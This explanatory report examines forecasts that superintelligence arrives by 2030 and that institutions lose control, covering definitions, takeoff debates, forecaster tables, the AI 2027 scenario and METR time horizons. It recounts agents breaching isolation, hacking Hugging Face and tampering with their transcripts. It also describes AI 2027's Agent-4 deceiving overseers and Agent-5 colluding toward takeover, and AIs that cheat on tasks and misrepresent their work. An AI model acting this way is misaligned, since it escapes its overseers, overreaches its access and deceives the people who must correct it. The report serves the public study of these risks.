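# Superintelligence by 2030 and the loss of human control: the forecasts, the arguments and the gradual alternative

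## What is being claimed?

Superintelligence, or ASI, is artificial intelligence that greatly outperforms the best humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. No such system exists. Some researchers and heads of AI companies expect one by about 2030, and some of them also expect governments, companies and other human institutions to lose control as it arrives. Mathematicians were writing about the idea in the 1950s, and one of them, I. J. Good, later made a prediction of when it would arrive that proved wrong.

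There are two claims, that superintelligence will arrive by 2030 and that humans will lose control, and either could be true without the other. Superintelligence could arrive in 2029 and stay under control. According to *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), the engineer Eric Drexler agreed that superhuman machines were near and threatened the human status quo, but he thought people could restrain them with rules or physical confinement and use their results safely. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, thought confinement was hopeless. He compared it to being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than you do. Within a few years of your own time, you would come up with some "helpful advice" that happened to set you free. He thought rules would fail too, because rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine plainly less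 able than its unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the rivals.

People could also lose control much later, or without any superintelligence. Max Tegmark, an AI researcher at MIT, told reporters in September 2026 that the probability of losing control over "the next few decades" is "way above 50%" if an unfettered race goes on (CBS News, *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*). This estimate doesn't commit him to any view about 2030. Even without superintelligence, people across an economy could hand so many decisions to merely competent AI systems that nobody could practically take them back.

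### How far above people?

In 1965 I. J. Good, then working in Oxford, defined an "ultraintelligent machine" in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* as one that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever.

The best-known recent definition comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. In October 2025 it began collecting signatures for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and controllable, and strong public support. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* describes AI companies' goal as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), uses a weaker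 definition, under which the AI need only outperform all humans at *most* cognitive tasks. This difference could move a forecast by years, because a machine that beats everyone at mathematics, programming and most desk work but cannot run a laboratory might meet the weaker definition and fail the stricter one.

"All humans" is also ambiguous, since it could mean each person individually or everyone working together. Tegmark told CBS News that a cluster of AIs smarter than all eight billion people combined "would certainly count", but that doesn't settle how much less capability would be enough.

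The philosopher Nick Bostrom asked instead, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in what way the machine would be better. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, describes his three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects. According to EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*, Bostrom requires their joint performance to vastly outstrip that of any current cognitive system across many very general domains.

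Speed alone may not make a mind much more capable. Vinge doubted that a dog's mind, run at enormous speed for a thousand subjective years, would arrive at a single human insight. But Bostrom thought that any of the three forms could eventually produce the others, and the collective form can start with individuals no cleverer than an expert. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that if AI systems reached expert level at AI research and cost about as much to run as today's, one leading developer's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, whereas the leading companies now employ thousands.

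### AGI, takeoff and self-improvement

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a lower bar than superintelligence. It means AI that roughly matches skilled humans across most cognitive work. Forecasters disagree about what "roughly", "skilled" and "most" require, so a predicted date for AGI is hard to interpret without the forecaster's definition.

Takeoff is the period between roughly human-level AI and superintelligence. Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it took minutes to days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries. A takeoff of months now usually counts as fast, and one of several years as slow. Some people who argue for a "slow" takeoff therefore expect one that Bostrom would have called moderate.

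Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) applies the term even to cases where humans still do nearly all the work or where the gains soon stop. An intelligence explosion is the strong version, in which progress keeps getting faster and years of normal progress happen in months. Under the broad definition, a company can truthfully report recursive self-improvement when there is no sign of an intelligence explosion.

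Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Loss of control means that people and their institutions can no longer correct, stop or steer AI systems. If operators can still switch off and retrain a misaligned system, they have not lost control of it, though it may still cause expensive problems. One way to lose control is an AI takeover, in which AI systems pursuing their own goals gain decisive power and people cannot take it back.

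### What would institutions lose?

The institutions in question are legislatures, regulators, courts, armed forces, company boards and markets. For any of them, controlling a technology means knowing what it does, deciding what to allow, enforcing the decision, and reversing it if it turns out to be a mistake. With medicines, for example, a regulator learns from trials what a drug does and grants or refuses a licence, inspectors and courts enforce the decision, and the drug can be recalled if approving it was a mistake.

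Advanced AI makes each of these less reliable. Companies use their newest systems internally first, and Chan and colleagues warn that companies could automate much of their research without outsiders seeing it, because current reporting rules either do not cover internal use adequately or do not specify what to report. Deciding also takes time, and Chan and colleagues expect progress during an intelligence explosion to move faster than normal policymaking.

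Enforcement has already failed once. In July 2026 OpenAI set roughly 1,200 AI agents, supposedly isolated from one another, to work on cybersecurity tests. Chan and colleagues recount that the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got unauthorised internet access, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. More capable systems might keep running outside their operators' infrastructure in networks that are hard to shut down, and there may be no procedure for recalling them.

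It also matters who keeps control. Chan and colleagues argue that existing checks between states, companies and branches of government work only while nobody can vastly out-think and out-execute everybody else. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario AI 2027, does not think the companies can control superintelligence. But in a post quoted by CBS News, he adds that if they did succeed, the superintelligences would obey "a tiny handful of people". Strictly speaking, that would not be loss of control, since somebody could still stop the machines, but parliaments and courts might be little better off.

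### Early forecasts

Alan Turing raised the worry about thinking machines in 1951. He supposed that people might keep the machines subservient by cutting the power at strategic moments, but said that we should still feel greatly humbled (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*). The feedback argument comes from *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959), which predicted an "explosion" once a machine could design a better machine, and left open whether the result would be Utopia or the extermination of the human race.

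Good's 1965 paper gives the standard form of the argument. An ultraintelligent machine would surpass people at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so it could design machines better than people can, including better versions of itself. The first one would therefore be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. Even so, Good opened the paper by declaring that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He also thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century, which did not happen.

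Vinge was more careful with his dates. At a NASA-sponsored symposium in 1993, he predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist "within thirty years" and that the human era would end shortly after. He knew such predictions had a poor record, and cited a colleague's complaint that AI enthusiasts had been making them for thirty years. He therefore gave a specific window, saying he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in 2023 without a superintelligence, but the window closes in 2030, the date now under discussion. I would not give him much credit for that yet, since the window was 25 years wide and he based it largely on the trend in computer hardware.

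Extrapolating a smooth trend can produce a badly wrong forecast. In 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve to two thousand years of world population and found that it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) revisits their forecast a month before that date.

### The argument about speed

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on a blog about whether a generally intelligent AI could improve itself very quickly, or "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which uses its tools to improve its tools, keeps the improvements to itself, and plans to emerge only when it can dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

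The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. Engelbart's team produced the mouse and a working hypertext system, but lost most of its funding in the early 1970s without having displaced much. Hanson's explanation was that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. A small team or a single AI has no obvious way to do without that community.

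Yudkowsky attributed the difference to recursion, meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further improvement. A computer mouse helps an engineer work without changing the engineer's brain, whereas an AI that improves AI changes the system making the improvements. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he thought the process could take anywhere from a few hours to a few years, depending on when one starts counting, but not decades.

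The two were also arguing about control, because the answer determines how many rivals remain. Hanson listed leaked information, shared standards and dependence on suppliers among the things that keep a winner from pulling far ahead. If these also apply to AI, many developers will reach each level of capability at about the same time, and competitors, courts and regulators can still check any one of them. But competitors, courts and regulators probably can't check a project that improves in private until nobody can match it.

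In 2018 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test for distinguishing slow takeoff from fast. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. He argued that slow takeoff was more likely because a somewhat worse version of a powerful AI is easier to build, comes earlier and already has large effects. Even a slow takeoff would be much faster than current growth, since doubling in four years means growing by about 19 per cent a year, compared with roughly 3 per cent now.

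Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, checked whether the world economy had ever doubled in some number of years without first having doubled in four times as many. He found one apparent case, between 4000 and 3000 BC, and a less certain one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. He did not list the Industrial Revolution. Records from those early millennia are sparse, so his findings are weak evidence either way.

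The test can wrongly classify smooth progress as a fast takeoff. *a slow takeoff might still look fast* illustrates this with a simple model in which AI substitutes perfectly for human labour. If AI output triples every year, the economy first doubles within a year when AI output grows from equalling human output to three times as much. The economy has already roughly doubled over the four years before that, so the takeoff counts as slow. If AI output quadruples every year instead, the first one-year doubling comes when AI output grows from half of human output to twice as much. The economy has grown by only about half over the previous four years, so the takeoff counts as fast, even though AI output grew at a steady rate. The test would also miss an AI system that seized power before it had done much paid work.

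### What has to go wrong, and in what order

The claim that superintelligence will arrive by about 2030 and that institutions will lose control as it does usually rests on five steps. Each step assumes the ones before it, and Chan and colleagues give reasons why most of the steps might fail.

1. AI systems soon match human experts at AI research. They are improving quickly, but they still cheat on tasks, misrepresent their work and sometimes need people to step in.
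2. Their work feeds back into better AI systems fast enough to accelerate progress. Ideas may get harder to find, experiments need computing power, some tasks may resist automation, and training runs take months.
3. The loop continues all the way to superintelligence. AI could instead become superhuman in narrow fields such as mathematics and hacking long before it does so generally.
4. Developers fail to align the resulting systems or to contain them. The same AI researchers could speed up safety work too.
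5. Institutions fail to correct the failure in time. If capabilities spread to many actors, some checks on power may survive, and slow experiments and supply chains may buy time.

A conclusion that depends on several steps is less likely than it may seem. If each of the five steps had an 80 per cent chance given the ones before it, the chance of all five would be about one in three; at 50 per cent each, it would be about 3 per cent. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. The steps also affect each other. If an intelligence explosion, the second step, compresses years of progress into months, it leaves less time to align the systems or pass laws, which makes the last two failures more likely. Multiplying probabilities that were estimated as if the steps were independent could therefore give too low an answer.

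The timing claim requires only the first three steps to happen by 2030, and they can all happen without the last two. The probability that all five happen covers only one route to losing control, so someone who finds that route far-fetched still has to consider those that need no intelligence explosion.

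## Who expects superintelligence by 2030, and how sure are they?

Only a few people have published a date or a probability for superintelligence itself. Many more have forecast AGI, or the point at which AI can do AI research without people, and some of them expect superintelligence to follow about a year later.

Paul Christiano, who argued in 2018 that a slow takeoff was more likely than a fast one, now gives one of the shortest forecasts. He runs the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026, though he speaks for himself. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), a podcast interview from November, he put "maybe a 1/3 chance" on superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. By superintelligence he meant AI that is much better than people at almost everything and that people would have very little chance of controlling.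 So even he thinks it probably won't arrive by November 2027. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he also told an audience in Toronto that there was "really no evidence" of a slowdown in the next four years, and that by then the world could have billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything.

His estimate for losing control is lower. He told Patel that the risk of an AI takeover within a year was more like 10 per cent than 1 per cent. In September he had put catastrophic loss of control at 4 per cent within one year and 15 per cent within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). He described the risk in different words each time, so the gap between the figures may overstate how much his view changed. He says any such number is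 a subjective opinion.

Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, forecasts two milestones that would come shortly before superintelligence. The first is a superhuman AI researcher, so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. The second is top-expert-dominating AI, which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November that they all expected the superhuman researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave top-expert-dominating AI a 35 to 65 per cent chance of arriving before 2028.

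Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety group Redwood Research, expects both steps later. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt*, recorded in mid-2026, he estimated that AI research would be fully automated in 2030 or 2031 and that AI would beat all humans on the job in about 2033. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, told Reed (2026) in June that he expected full superintelligence in roughly two to three years.

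Company leaders tend to announce goals and expectations without probabilities. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, wrote in his September 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* that superintelligence was possible in "a few thousand days", though it might take longer. Two thousand days from then falls in March 2030, and three thousand in December 2032. According to The Gentle Light, OpenAI also aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though Altman says the company may miss that goal. Anthropic, led by Dario Amodei, said in 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* interprets this as AI that can do virtually all AI research by itself, and virtually all remote scientific work in most fields.

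Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November 2026 that superintelligence was arriving, but he gave no date. *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) quotes his argument that AI is now intelligent enough to greatly surpass people in every field and lacks only "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". A day earlier, an Anthropic mathematician had claimed to have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, with help from the company's AI model Claude. Mathematicians were still checking the proof when Wang posted. Even a correct proof would be little help in estimating how long it will take to supply the know-how and experimentation that Wang says are missing.

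Others expect to wait much longer. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, has said that human-level AI will take at least a decade and probably much more. He thinks large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, will not reach it. The philosopher Toby Ord says in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026) that transformative AI is likely a decade away, and argues for planning around a broad range of dates.

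Forecasts also come from surveys and forecasting platforms. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, questioned a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting world events). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported their answers that June. AI Impacts surveyed thousands of published AI researchers in late 2023, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reported the results. Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter a forecast.

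**Superintelligence, or something close to it**

| Forecaster | Made | Milestone | Date or probability | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, to Patel | November 2026 | AI much better than people at almost everything | About 1 in 3 within a year | Developers do not slow down |
| Lifland and colleagues, including Kokotajlo | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
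| Irving, to Reed | June 2026 | Full superintelligence | Mid-2028 to mid-2029 | – |
| Altman | September 2024 | Superintelligence | "A few thousand days", so 2030 or later | Possible, but may take longer |
| Greenblatt | Mid-2026 | AI that beats all humans on the job | Median about 2033 | – |
| Wang | November 2026 | AI that greatly surpasses people in every field | "Arriving", no date | He says the path is not inevitable |

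**AGI and automated AI research**

| Forecaster | Made | Milestone | Date or probability | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Amodei | 2025 | "Powerful AI" | By early 2027 | – |
| Lifland and colleagues, including Kokotajlo | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| OpenAI | Target still in place in September 2026 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | A goal, not a forecast |
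| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | Median August 2028 | – |
| Greenblatt | Mid-2026 | Full automation of AI research | Median 2030–31 | – |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "First general AI system" | Median October 2032 | – |
| LeCun | 2024 | Human-level AI | At least a decade, probably much more | – |
| Karpathy | October 2025 | AGI | About a decade | – |
| Ord | July 2026 | Transformative AI | Likely a decade | – |
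| Forecasting Research Institute panel | April–May 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) | AGI arrives before 2100, which the panel gives 80% |
| AI Impacts survey | Late 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2047 | Science continues without major disruption |

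### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 3 April 2025) is the best-known account of superintelligence arriving this decade. It calls the arrival of superintelligence by the end of the decade "strikingly plausible" and narrates month by month how it might happen. The other authors were Eli Lifland, who ranks first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard, Thomas Larsen, who founded the Center for AI Policy, and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student. Scott Alexander, a blogger, rewrote their material to make it more readable. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* also lists the investor Jonas Vollmer as a member of the team.

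In The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), Kokotajlo forecasts that AI will become a superhuman coder in early 2027 and a superhuman AI researcher by the middle of that year. In late 2027 or early 2028 it would become a superintelligent AI researcher, which knows more than people do about building advanced AI, and general superintelligence would follow soon after.

The story is about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose models each speed up the research that produces the next. In 2026, Agent-1 makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress about one and a half times as fast. China steals the next model, Agent-2, in early 2027. Agent-3 is the superhuman coder, and by mid-2027 OpenBrain's research is running at ten times its normal speed. By September the company has Agent-4, a superhuman AI researcher, and makes a year of algorithmic progress in about a week.

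OpenBrain's safety researchers then find signs that Agent-4 is misaligned and plans to make its successor loyal to itself, and somebody leaks their memo to the press. With China only a few months behind, a committee of company and government officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4. The scenario has a different ending for each decision.

In the "race" ending, the committee carries on. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve its own goals, and Agent-5 makes itself so useful that officials let it run more and more of the economy and the armed forces. It reaches a secret understanding with China's AI, and in 2030 the AI kills nearly everybody with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee restricts Agent-4, and researchers catch it lying and shut it down. They go back to older models and build safer ones whose reasoning people can read. Superintelligence still arrives in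 2028 and obeys people, but only a small committee of them, as Kokotajlo has warned.

The authors were never confident that AGI would arrive in 2027. When they published the scenario, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. In January 2026 they corrected press reports that said otherwise, in a post that Longterm Wiki summarises. A forecast like theirs has a long tail of late dates and little room for early ones, so the most likely year comes before the median.

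### Later, then earlier again

Their dates first moved later. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released in December, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind AI 2027 had. The group had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. The Gentle Light gives 2034 as the revised date for superintelligence. Lifland's median forecast for AGI was 2031 in April 2025 and 2035 in November.

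These forecasts moved earlier during 2026. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder, an AI that can do all the coding work of a leading AI project, went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's forecast moved by a similar amount. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their timelines slightly more in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and felt somewhat surer of them, because they had found new ways to estimate when coding would be automated.

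The largest revision came less than three months later. METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI had caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland, who had expected a superhuman AI researcher around 2030, now expected one in 2027.

In August even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive in the group, had put the chance of a speed-up this large by November at less than 4 per cent. It seems to have happened anyway, so either the model was badly wrong or the measurement is. Lifland and colleagues mostly blame the model, but say they could not reach strong conclusions about which part of it failed. The measurement is still weak evidence for moving a date by three years, even if the direction is right. METR would not be surprised by a true figure anywhere between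 1.3 and 3 times the historical rate. Its estimate covers one company, and Infobae reports that it rests on weeks of work with private data that METR could not publish.

The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, accepts the direction but thinks some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. If nobody slows down, he would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He also complains that much of the evidence was available months earlier, and that forecasters who needed METR to confirm the companies' claims updated too late.

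### How the scenario has held up

In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the 2025 figures in their scenario, AI 2027, with what had happened, and estimated that progress was running at roughly 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. They were grading their own work, but the method they preferred, averaging over categories, gave a lower result (58 to 66 per cent) than averaging over individual predictions (75 per cent) or taking the median prediction (84 per cent).

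The scenario has AI going from full automation of coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027. At 65 per cent of that pace, the same progress would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. In July 2026 the authors raised their estimate of the pace to about 75 per cent, which by the same calculation gives roughly August 2027 to the end of 2028. They expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly, which would push the dates back, leaving aside any help from AI itself.

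By August the range in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* was 70 to 90 per cent. In November Lifland and colleagues wrote that, if METR is right, AI was speeding up research by an amount the scenario doesn't reach until five months later. This comparison covers one quantity at one company, whereas the earlier grades covered many quantities, so it doesn't mean that the world as a whole is ahead of the scenario. But AI's contribution to research is the quantity that matters most for the rest of the scenario, because everything after early 2027 depends on it.

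### Why the dates are decades apart

On 22 November 2026, Elon Musk responded to the claimed Riemann proof by announcing that "unequivocal super intelligence has arrived", according to Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’*. A proof in one field does not meet this report's definition of superintelligence. Musk and LeCun could agree on every fact about today's systems and still disagree by more than a decade about when superintelligence arrives.

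Careful forecasters use different definitions too. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to imagine AI that outperforms a very good professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, from law to management. Metaculus doesn't require such broad professional ability, but its "first general AI system" must pass a long adversarial Turing test and assemble a complicated model car. Futures of Intelligence's *The Most Likely Timeline to AGI* (2026) argues that most debates about AGI dates are really about definitions.

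Forecasts in the AI Impacts survey depended heavily on how the question was worded. Respondents gave machines a 50 per cent chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. When the question was about every *occupation* instead, the date was 2116. The answers should have been close, because an occupation is made up of tasks and both questions were about what machines could do, whether or not anybody chose to use them. Many respondents evidently had no settled view, and quoting only one of the dates can make the same researchers seem to think such machines are either near or far off.

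People also mean different things by "loss of control". Lifland wrote in November that he was very worried humanity might no longer be in control of its future within 3 to 12 months. Thezvi quoted readers who asked what Lifland meant. One of them, an OpenAI employee, pointed out that some people use such phrases as a euphemism for human extinction, while others mean something like gradual disempowerment.

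Subtracting one median date from another can also give a misleading estimate of the time between two events. Greenblatt's medians for automated AI research and for AI that beats everyone are two or three years apart, yet he expects the gap to be less than a year. In a hypothetical example, automation is equally likely in 2027, 2029, 2031, 2033 or 2035. Superintelligence follows one year later with a probability of 60 per cent, and ten years later otherwise. The median date for automation is then 2031 and the median gap is one year, but the median date for superintelligence is 2036, because the slow cases make it later.

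Many of the short forecasts also assume that nobody slows down. If a forecaster gives a milestone in 2027 a 60 per cent chance without a slowdown, but thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of a slowdown that would rule it out, the overall chance is 42 per cent, which is less than even. Slowdowns do happen, and in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), Wang says that Meta delayed the launch of its Muse model for months to work on safety. According to Infobae, Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50 per cent if the industry develops AI by the fastest possible route, but he expects the real chance to be much lower because he thinks the industry will not take that route.

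The Forecasting Research Institute's medians of 2050 and 2047 apply only if AGI arrives this century, which the panel thinks 80 per cent likely. Taken at face value, these figures imply that the experts see about a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050, and that their unconditional median is some years later.

Who is asked also matters. Everyone in the superintelligence table works or has worked at an AI company or on AI safety, and people who think powerful AI is near have a strong reason to choose those jobs. The researchers surveyed by AI Impacts are a broader group, but publishing machine learning papers doesn't make someone good at predicting the field. Anyone can join Metaculus, so it attracts people who already find the question interesting.

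Some forecasters also have something to gain. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic need investors to pay for data centres, and investors have more reason to pay if superintelligence is imminent. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*, points out that Wang's post came in a week when the Nasdaq lost its entire gain for 2026. Wang followed the post with praise for Meta's safety record. AI safety groups raise money too, and urgency helps them. Infobae attributes that observation to Gizmodo, which thought it cynical to consider only that motive. LeCun has started a company to build an alternative to large language models, so he benefits if investors believe that those models are a dead end. Motives like these are a reason to look for evidence from people without them, but they don't show that a predicted date is wrong. Christiano is calling on AI developers to pause work that OpenAI makes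 money from, even though he is on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

### Who has been right so far?

People have predicted human-level machines too early since the early days of computing. I. J. Good's forecast for the twentieth century was wrong, as the previous section described. In 1965, the year of Good's paper, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. Musk told the *New York Times* in July 2020 that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years. That deadline passed sixteen months before he said superintelligence had arrived.

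Over the last few years, however, forecasters have mostly underestimated measurable progress. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best AI score a year later on MATH, a set of competition maths problems. They expected about 13 per cent, and a Google model reached 50 per cent. In a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2022, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6 per cent. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores in July 2025. The institute has since said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

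In October 2026, *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared several groups' forecasts with AI progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been a little too optimistic. Todd found that his own forecasts from March 2025 were also too slow, even though he had argued then that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. In the interview, as quoted by thezvi, Christiano says he underestimated progress too, and calls its speed the most obvious thing he has got wrong.

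Kokotajlo has the best-known forecasting success. He and his colleagues say that his 2021 piece *What 2026 Looks Like* predicted chain-of-thought reasoning, $100 million training runs and sweeping export controls on AI chips, all more than a year before ChatGPT. The list is impressive, but his co-authors compiled it, and they also admit that he got many things wrong.

None of these tests involved superintelligence. A forecaster can be right about mathematics scores and wrong about whether they lead to AI that runs a laboratory. The trial was also short, at 18 months, and progress happened to speed up during it, so somebody who always predicted fast progress would have done well without any special insight.

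AI systems now equal or beat top humans on traditional forecasting questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. But when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier on conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else does, they did significantly worse. A forecast of superintelligence that assumes no slowdown answers a conditional question.

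Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders said would happen in six months tended to take six to eighteen. He derived it from short-range predictions, so it may not hold over several years. If it did, Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027, made about two years ahead, would come true between early 2027 and early 2031.

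## How do forecasters get from measured trends to a date?

Most forecasters who explain their method measure how fast AI has been improving, then extend the trend to the level of ability they think would let AI take over AI research. The best-known graph of this trend comes from METR, the non-profit that also estimated Anthropic's rate of progress. The AI Futures Project has called METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Witkin quotes this phrase in *Against the METR graph*, but thinks the test provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers.

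### How METR measures a time horizon

An ordinary benchmark is a fixed set of questions, so it can't show further improvement once models answer nearly all of them, and scores on a harder replacement aren't comparable with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains how METR solved this problem. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to do it, which puts very easy and very hard tasks on one scale.

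Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed people with relevant expertise on mostly software tasks. The shortest were 66 small pieces of software work that take one to thirty seconds, and the longest included research-engineering problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. AI models then attempted the same tasks, and a program scored the results. For each model, the researchers fitted an S-shaped (logistic) curve relating its success rate to task length. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

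If *h* is the model's 50% time horizon and *t* is the time a person needs for a task, the model's odds of success on the curve are (*h*/*t*)^*k*, where *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the odds are even. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those figures make *k* about 0.6, so each doubling of task length cuts the model's odds by about a third. On the same curve, the horizon for 95% reliability would be under two minutes.

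A time horizon of five hours means that a model succeeds at about half of the test tasks that take a person five hours, though the model may finish them in a few minutes. Nearly all the tasks are in software and related fields, so the figure doesn't show that the model can do half of all five-hour work. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defends task length as a measure on the grounds that AI agents often have the skill for each step but fail at stringing many steps together.

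### How fast the horizon doubles

GPT-2 had a time horizon of about two seconds in 2019. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In March 2026 METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and put its horizon at 16 hours or more.

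Estimates of the doubling time vary, mainly with the years they cover. In January 2026 METR (2026) revised its set of tasks and found that the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates are closer to four months, the figure in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A horizon that doubles every 196 days grows to between three and four times its length in a year, while one that doubles every 89 days grows to 17 times its length.

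A forecaster who uses the 89-day figure must assume that whatever sped up progress in 2024 will continue. One likely cause is reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding successful attempts. It works best where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. It did not find the same acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test that gives models no external tools, but it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. If companies got a one-off gain by moving computing power into reinforcement learning, the doubling time could lengthen again once they have little more to move.

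### From 16 hours to a working year

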